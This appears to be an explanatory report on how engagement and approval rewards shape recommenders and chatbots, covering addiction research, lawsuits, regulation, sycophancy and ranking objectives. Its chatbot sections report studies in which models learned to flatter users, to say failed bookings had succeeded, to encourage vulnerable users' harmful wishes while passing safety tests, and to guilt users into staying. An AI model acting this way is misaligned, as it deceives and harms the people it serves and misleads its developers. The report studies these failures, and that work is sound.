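In these invented figures, ranking by engagement adds only 10 minutes of total use but 25 minutes of unwanted use. If people wanted 95 of the 100 minutes, either ranking would produce 5 unwanted minutes, and the engagement ranking would be more engaging without being more addictive. The limits people set with the time-limit tool show how much use they want, so they could be used to measure the third column.

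An experiment on a large short-video platform shows how a recommender can increase late-night use even when the company is trying to reduce it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. The platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase continued for weeks after the campaign ended.

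Luo and colleagues think the recommender had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. When these users watched the celebrities' bedtime reminders, the system learned this and recommended more celebrity videos. In behavioural data, staying up to watch a bedtime reminder from a celebrity looks like wanting more celebrity videos late at night.

The evidence for the rise in use is solid, because the platform assigned users at random. The explanation is less certain, although changes in what the feed showed after the campaign support it. But every user had a recommender with the same objective, so the experiment doesn't compare ranking for engagement with anything else. Luo and colleagues also describe the change as a better match between users and videos, and some viewers may have been happy with their extra hour.

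An app's design can change how people use it even if the ranking stays the same. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared three ways of interrupting people who were scrolling through short videos: a pop-up message, vibrations and a visual effect. The pop-up made people stop soonest, but it quickly lost its influence on those who ignored it. The visual effect took longer to work, but users continued to find it effective. People with low self-control benefited most from the pop-up. Such interruptions can only help if some people are scrolling on impulse, but the study doesn't show whether the ranking, the endless supply of videos or something else causes the impulsive scrolling.

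The model of an impulsive and a reflective self gives good reason to expect that ranking for engagement increases unwanted use, because it favours whatever people find hard to leave. There is no direct measurement of how large the increase is.

### Is compulsive use an addiction?

By the economists' definition, many participants in the 2020 experiment were addicted to some degree. Psychiatrists use a narrower definition. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no entry for social media addiction. The World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018.

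Some researchers think the addiction label does harm by turning ordinary behaviour into a disease. In *Are We Overpathologizing Everyday Life?* (2015), Joël Billieux and colleagues argued that researchers were taking the symptoms of drug addiction, rewording them to fit one popular activity after another, and then identifying people as addicted. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2017. A behaviour would count as an addiction only if it caused lasting distress or serious impairment. It would not count if another disorder explained it better or if the person was using it to cope with something else.

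The 2020 experiment's survey illustrates these critics' concern. In it, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41 per cent had at least one sign of more severe addiction. One of the listed signs was checking one's phone immediately on waking, which more than 70 per cent did often or always. Only 19 per cent felt that their phone made their life worse. A questionnaire that treated any single sign as a diagnosis would class most of these participants as addicted, though Allcott and colleagues did not use theirs that way.

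The argument for calling heavy use an addiction is that addiction doesn't require a drug. Gambling involves none, and Allcott and colleagues point out that social media resembles gambling apps because it is available at all hours and companies constantly refine it through A/B tests. They also found the two features that economists look for in cigarettes and alcohol. This is a reasonable case for studying heavy use with the same methods. But a person can waste 100 minutes a day and regret it without the breakdown in work, health or relationships that a clinician would look for.

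Mental illness is distinct from compulsive use. A person might develop depression from bullying or from comparing themselves with others online, even if they spent only as long there as they intended. Studies that Allcott and colleagues cite found that Facebook and Instagram modestly reduced happiness and increased anxiety and depression among adults and college students. These average effects on symptoms don't show that the typical user has a disorder.

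Most of this evidence comes from adults. Participants in the 2020 experiment were 34 on average, and none were under 18. The effects were similar for those under 30, but teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of doing so. They may also gain more from being in touch with friends. The lawsuits are mostly about children and teenagers, so the best experiments don't cover the group that courts and regulators want to protect.

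### What did the Los Angeles jury decide?

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a young woman known as K.G.M. a total of $6 million. Hers was the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict. Meta then appealed, challenging the conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

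Targets for time spent are relevant here because they show what a company was trying to do. YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day, for example, shows that it wanted people to watch more, much as a television channel wants more viewers. But a target doesn't show that the extra hours were compulsive, or that they made anyone ill.

The jury in the negligence case had to decide whether it was more likely than not that the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this had contributed substantially to one person's injury. Its verdict is not a scientific finding, and because the jury considered the products as a whole, the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ranking.

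A jury can correctly find that one user was badly harmed even if the average effect is small. If one user in forty lost 2 standard deviations of well-being and nobody else lost anything, the average loss would be 0.05 standard deviations, about the size that the deactivation experiments found. Those experiments were too short, and averaged results over too many people, to identify the one in forty. A correct verdict about that user would provide almost no evidence about the other thirty-nine.

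Other juries may decide differently. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* reports that a second Los Angeles case, by two plaintiffs against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October 2026. The plaintiffs' complaints include endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of how many days in a row two friends have been in contact.

### Meta's settlement with the states

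On 18 August 2026 a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, alleging that it had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. The states also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting a "Take a Break" feature that very few teenagers used (WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Mosseri defended the company's record in court.

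Meta settled eight days into the trial. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta will pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules and payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore establishes even less than the verdict does, since both sides may settle simply to avoid the risk of losing.

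The agreement is now binding. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways round the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. But she said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", and the same day entered the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce (Daily Journal).

The main terms, as set out in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), apply to users under 18:

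| Term | Now | If rival platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit, which only a parent can lift | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default overnight block, which only a parent can lift | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | off overnight and in school hours | the same |
| Counts of likes and reactions | hidden | the same |
| Non-personalised feed | available as an option | the same |

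According to EPIC, teenagers can also turn off autoplay, and parents can make either this setting or the non-personalised feed the default. None of the terms in these summaries changes what Meta's ordinary ranking rewards, so a teenager who keeps the personalised feed can still get one that optimises for engagement, for up to two hours a day. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement also doesn't change infinite scroll.

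### What a time limit does to the reward

The two-hour limit is a constraint from outside the reward. If $m_d$ is the number of minutes a teenager spends on the apps on day $d$, the recommender's problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_d \le 120 \text{ for every day } d$$

A two-hour limit rules out a third hour however much engagement it would add, whereas a large enough gain in engagement could outweigh a penalty for long sessions in the reward.

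Suppose one teenager would spend 200 minutes a day on a platform without a limit and another would spend 60, and the platform finds a change to the feed that makes people stay 10 per cent longer. Without a limit, it gains 20 minutes from the first teenager and 6 from the second. With the two-hour limit, it gains nothing from the first, who already reaches the limit, but still gains 6 minutes from the second. The limit protects the heaviest users and removes the platform's reason to hold them for longer that day, but it doesn't change the incentive for anyone below two hours.

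A limit also doesn't improve the quality of those two hours. A feed that fills them gets the same reward for 120 minutes of viewing, whether the videos are good or bad.

The 2020 experiment offers some support for limits that apply unless people opt out. When Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting limits, 89 per cent set them, whereas people rarely use the tools in settings menus. But those adults chose their own limits, and 22 per cent of them had almost no unwanted use. A single limit for all teenagers will cut some time that they and their parents would consider well spent, though a parent can lift it.

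How easily people can override a limit also matters. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave participants versions of the tool with an instant override, a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no override at all. The idea behind a delay is that a temptation may fade within minutes, while a real need to use the app will not. They have not determined which length is best. Under the settlement, a parent decides whether to override the limit, which is stricter for the teenager but depends on the parent paying attention.

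Teenagers who reach the limit can switch to another company's app. Meta (2026) said that the protections "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is in Meta's interest, but a limit on one company's apps may indeed move compulsive use elsewhere without reducing it. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and could check what happens. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outside researchers may never see the results.

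### European and New York rules on feeds

In February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The company could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

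The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that this time the list of addictive features included personalised recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November the EU told TikTok to change its main "For You" feed. Like the verdict, preliminary findings apply a legal standard. They carry less weight than a final decision because the company has not yet fully answered the regulator's case.

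New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, goes further by prohibiting algorithmic feeds for users under 18 unless a parent consents. A rule like this could also supply some of the missing evidence by letting researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over 18. Both groups would have the same infinite scroll and autoplay, but their feeds would often differ. If nothing else changed at 18, and the researchers measured both how much time people wanted to spend and how much they spent, the comparison would show whether the ranking itself adds to unwanted use.

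## What happens when chatbots are rewarded for pleasing or keeping users?

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing them from a catalogue, so rewarding it for pleasing people can change what it tells them about their health or their quarrels.

Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good replies, then train it further by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reward combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

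A developer can train a chatbot directly on users' ratings, treating each thumbs-up as a good example and each thumbs-down as a bad one. But most replies get no rating, so a developer may instead train a reward model on the ratings and use it to score every reply. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several replies and picks the one with the highest score, takes fewer resources and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

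### Is approval a better proxy than watch time?

Approval has one clear advantage over watch time because people can disapprove of something that held their attention. Time is also especially ambiguous for an assistant, since a long conversation may mean that the user was fascinated or that the first few answers were wrong.

Users usually rate a reply within moments of reading it. Someone who asks about a business plan rates the chatbot's praise before finding out whether the plan works. Users also can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. A reward based on their approval can therefore encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for example by flattering them or agreeing with their mistakes.

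Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it through both stages of training. A reward model often learns from pairs of replies, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that raters prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$, and $r$ is the reward. If raters choose a reply that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55 per cent of the time, the agreeing reply gets about 0.2 more reward.

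Next, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. If the original model agreed with the false belief in 30 per cent of its replies, and all agreeing replies have the same 0.2 advantage, the figure rises to 34 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 54 per cent at $\beta = 5$ and 76 per cent at $\beta = 10$. A model that knows the facts well changes less. If it agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first, it would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time at $\beta = 5$.

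Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the advantage and hold agreement at 30 per cent. It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, because penalising all agreement would also punish the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

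The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Training could come to favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal gives them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising their share to 40 per cent puts the flattering reply ahead, by 7.2 to 6.8.

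OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, did not specifically measure sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update.

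The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in the reward. Users who reward flattery during training will probably also approve of it in a test. YouTube had a similar problem when it used watch time both to rank videos and to judge the results.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

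OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in the reward, but did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

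This account is plausible and unusually frank for a company. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The ratings signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Sycophancy since the rollback

Restoring the old version did not end sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and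 said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. Rewarding approval would therefore favour the version that gave worse advice, and rewarding return visits might do the same. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so the effect on real friendships could be smaller.

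Memory may make sycophancy worse. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited undeserved agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

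### Are human ratings to blame?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that training from human preferences, which developers and researchers often blame for sycophancy, is at most part of the explanation.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes a user's opinions and protects a user's self-image. By the end of fine-tuning on example replies, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

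This is good evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with ratings. It doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause of sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because these three models did not learn from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Fine-tuning examples can also come from existing models, as some of OpenAI's do. If preference training made those older models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy from their examples before it is trained on any ratings.

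Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at the ratings themselves. In each of three collections of human choices, they measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less so:

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
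| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, where the chatbot ought to agree. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement when users were mistaken about a moral or personal matter. Who gives the ratings, and what the developer asks them to judge, can therefore matter a lot. Shapira's calculation also shows that a weak preference does not always have a weak effect.

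Automated graders can introduce the same bias. The Meta researchers deliberately chose values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They asked a language model to turn these values into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the grades. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than in models trained with criteria that played down the same values.

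### Learning to manipulate the people who give the ratings

Flattery is a mild way to earn a good rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find worse ones. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

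| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A harmful choice that felt good at first | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

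The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely behaved this way. It also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real people would praise a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice.

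Training can reward a chatbot for harming susceptible users, however few they are. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 point for harmful encouragement and nothing for good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by giving each group the response it rewards. The extra 0.02 comes entirely from harming the susceptible users.

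In one attempted fix, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The other fix used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

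Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test that doesn't include the kind of user the chatbot has learned to exploit can't detect how the chatbot treats them. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations from the training data, which only the developer can do.

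The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers designed simulated people who reward harm, so the results can't show how many real people do. They also call the setting about risky choices unrealistic. Still, the result on small minorities makes the experiment harder to dismiss, since it requires only that some users give such ratings and that the chatbot can identify them. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

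### Companion bots trained for longer conversations

Chai, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, has described in detail how it rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues reported live tests with a chatbot that was small by the standards of the time in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

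They did not retrain the chatbot. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send. The reward model had learned from millions of earlier conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking, whether they would press a button to ask for a different reply, or both. Over 30 days, the researchers compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model:

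| What the reward model favoured | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer conversations increased conversation length the most and retention the least. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between 12.1 and 24.7 per cent is probably real, while the difference between 24.7 and 30.3 may be chance. A message can prompt a reply without making the user want to come back, so long sessions should not be treated as evidence of loyalty. The tests did not measure whether long sessions or loyalty were good for users. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people captivated by the chatbot would talk longer and return more often, much as YouTube had assumed that people who watched more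 were happier.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on the most-downloaded companion apps. In 37 per cent of them, the companion replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

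*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that every companion app it examined hid or delayed information about what users would have to pay for. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion platforms are finding ways to make money from conversation, for example by limiting how much people can say. If a company charges for more messages, it has a reason to make people want to send them.

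These findings are strong evidence that some apps try to hold on to their users, but they don't show that training rewarded the chatbots for doing so. When a companion answers a goodbye with an appeal to guilt, an outside observer can't tell from the reply whether its developer instructed it to do that, it is imitating clingy characters in fiction, or its training rewarded long conversations.

### Do general assistants optimise for time spent?

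In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits measure usefulness better than minutes of use, since people may still come back to an assistant that answers quickly. But people may also return for flattery, as participants in Cheng's experiments said they would. In a 2025 account of its launch process, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines in A/B tests. Engagement can therefore influence which version of ChatGPT people get, even if training never rewards minutes of use.

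On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. Sycophancy alone doesn't establish such a motive. OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o describes how a company could produce a sycophantic model by mistake while trying to learn from its users' ratings. Internal targets and launch test results would be better evidence of what the company wanted.

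### Does heavy chatbot use make people lonelier?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence.

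The team also ran a four-week trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the link isn't simply due to people who were already lonely using the chatbot more. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so something else, such as a relationship ending in the second week, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk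 to ChatGPT.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time spent with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so these changes don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed the average participant. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused either change.

Because people were randomly assigned to text or voice, the results do show that the chatbot's design affected how much they used it. Those given the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, about 40 per cent more than the 4.4 minutes for those given text. Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, although this advantage faded with heavy use. This second comparison is less reliable, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

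A companion can also relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the companion can't account for all of the improvement. Heavy use over months could still do harm, even if each session brings relief.

To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, perhaps with time limits like those in the 2020 social media experiment. To test the effect of the reward, they would have to give people chatbots that differ only in what their training rewarded, and follow the heaviest users separately.

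## How can one objective hold several values?

When a reward does damage by leaving something out, designers can add what is missing. They then have to decide how much of one thing they would give up for another, because a system that sorts videos or picks a reply must rank its options in a single order. In the invented GPT-4o example, the candid reply received a higher reward than the flattering one when users' ratings made up 20 per cent of the reward, but a lower one when they made up 40 per cent.

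### Weights and floors

The three videos used earlier show how such a decision works. For every thousand showings, the stream produces 1,200 minutes of viewing and 25 worthwhile views, the tutorial 640 minutes and 64 worthwhile views, and the clickbait 200 minutes and 40 worthwhile views.

The tutorial beats the clickbait on both counts, so the clickbait can be ruled out. Neither the stream nor the tutorial beats the other on both, so they lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which gaining on one count means losing on another. Finding the front rules out options like the clickbait, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is best.

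Designers usually choose by scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one number, most often with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{minutes} + w \times \text{worthwhile views}$$

The weight $w$ is an exchange rate, the number of minutes the designers would give up for one more worthwhile view. Per showing, the stream scores $1.20 + 0.025w$ and the tutorial scores $0.64 + 0.064w$. They tie at

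$$w = \frac{1.20 - 0.64}{0.064 - 0.025} \approx 14.4$$

Below that weight the site always shows the stream, and above it the site always shows the tutorial.

Alternatively, the site could maximise minutes under the constraint that showings average at least 0.05 worthwhile views each. The stream alone falls below this minimum and the tutorial alone exceeds it, so the best policy mixes them. If $x$ is the tutorial's share of showings, the mix meets the minimum when $0.025(1-x) + 0.064x = 0.05$, which gives $x \approx 0.64$.

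| Rule | Tutorial's share | Minutes per thousand showings | Worthwhile views per thousand showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 14$ | 0% | 1,200 | 25 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 15$ | 100% | 640 | 64 |
| Floor of 50 worthwhile views per thousand | 64% | 841 | 50 |

Raising the weight by one nearly halves the viewing time. No weight reliably produces the mixture, because at the tipping point every mixture scores the same, as happened with the cap on complaints.

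The floor also lets people outside the engineering team understand and check the intended trade. A weight of 14 means little to anyone who doesn't know the predictions it multiplies, and those predictions change. If an engineer improves the watch-time model and its estimate for the stream rises from 1.20 to 1.26 minutes, the tipping point moves to 15.9. A site with a weight of 15 then switches from the tutorial to the stream, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. With the floor, the mixture stays at 64 per cent tutorial.

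A real site would not flip so abruptly, because its viewers have different tipping points. Floors also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose the level, and 50 is no more obviously right than 14. If they choose 70, no mixture of these videos can reach it. The site gains nothing by exceeding a floor. And because the floor applies only to the average, the site could meet the floor of 50 by showing 64 per cent of people only tutorials and everyone else only streams.

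Setting a floor for each video, instead of for the average, can select a video that no weight would. Suppose the site adds an interview that brings 0.85 minutes and 0.040 worthwhile views per showing. Neither the stream nor the tutorial beats it on both measures, but a weighted sum never chooses it, because it outscores the stream only if $w$ is above 23 and the tutorial only if $w$ is below 9. If every video must bring at least 0.04 worthwhile views, the interview wins. A mixture of streams and tutorials with the same rate of worthwhile views would bring more viewing time, at 0.98 minutes per showing, so the interview makes sense only if the site cares about each showing and not just the average.

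### Two versions of YouTube's ranking

By 2019 YouTube was combining predictions of engagement and satisfaction to suggest what to watch next. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicted the two separately. The engagement predictions covered behaviour such as clicks and time spent watching, and the satisfaction predictions covered likes, dismissals and ratings.

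A single network that makes all these predictions can make some of them badly, because the patterns that help predict a click may not help predict a rating. The engineers therefore used several small networks, called experts, and gave each prediction its own gate, which set how much it drew on each expert. With eight experts, time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.45 per cent and satisfaction in surveys by 3.07 per cent, compared with a simpler network. Some of that improvement came from size, since the simpler network gained 0.10 and 1.89 per cent when it was enlarged to use the same amount of computing.

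Engagement and satisfaction could rise together because the predictions improved, so a joint rise doesn't show that the two never conflict. Better predictions push the whole Pareto front outwards, whereas a new weight moves the system along the existing front.

To get a final score, the 2019 system used what Zhao and colleagues call "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand. One formula of this kind is

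$$\text{score} = \text{minutes}^{a} \times \text{worthwhile views}^{b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the tutorial scores 0.041 and the stream scores 0.030. Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes would not change the order, because a product compares ratios. In a sum, it would make time count sixty times as much. A product also gives a score of zero to a video that nobody finds worthwhile, however long people watch it. But the order still depends on the choice of $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$, the stream scores higher if $b$ is below about 0.67.

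YouTube's later system, the Learned Ranking Function, starts from floors. Wu and colleagues write its task as

$$\max_{\pi} J^1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^k(\pi) \ge \beta_k \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, m$$

Here $J^1$ is the expected return from the primary reward, people's satisfaction with what they watch. The other $J^k$ are the expected returns from secondary rewards, and each $\beta_k$ is the minimum allowed value of the corresponding $J^k$.

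The system first estimates each video's "lift" for every reward, which is the return if the viewer clicks minus the return if they leave the page without clicking. Leaving has some value because the viewer may come back through the homepage or a search. When the engineers tried setting that value to zero, the suggestions beside videos contributed 0.2 per cent more to the main satisfaction metric, but the metric fell by 0.46 per cent across the whole platform.

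The system then sorts the videos by

$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \left(\text{lift}_1 + w_2\,\text{lift}_2 + \dots + w_m\,\text{lift}_m\right)$$

The two probabilities apply to a viewer who has reached that video in the list and may click it, leave the page or move on to the next video. Suppose video A has a 10 per cent chance of a click, a 10 per cent chance of making the viewer leave and a total lift of 10. Video B has a 4 per cent chance of a click, a 1 per cent chance of making the viewer leave and a total lift of 8. Multiplying the chance of a click by the lift puts A first, by 1.0 to 0.32. The formula puts B first, by 6.4 to 5, because most people who don't click B stay to look at A.

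To set the weights, YouTube occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the page. The system uses these random promotions to measure how well the combined lift correlates with each secondary reward. It then searches for weights that keep each correlation above a set minimum while changing the primary ranking as little as possible. If there is only one secondary reward and the primary ranking already meets the minimum, that reward's weight is zero.

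This enforces the floors only indirectly, because a minimum correlation with an immediate reward does not guarantee a minimum return over time. The system also still depends on human judgement, since the engineers tuned the constraint settings in live experiments.

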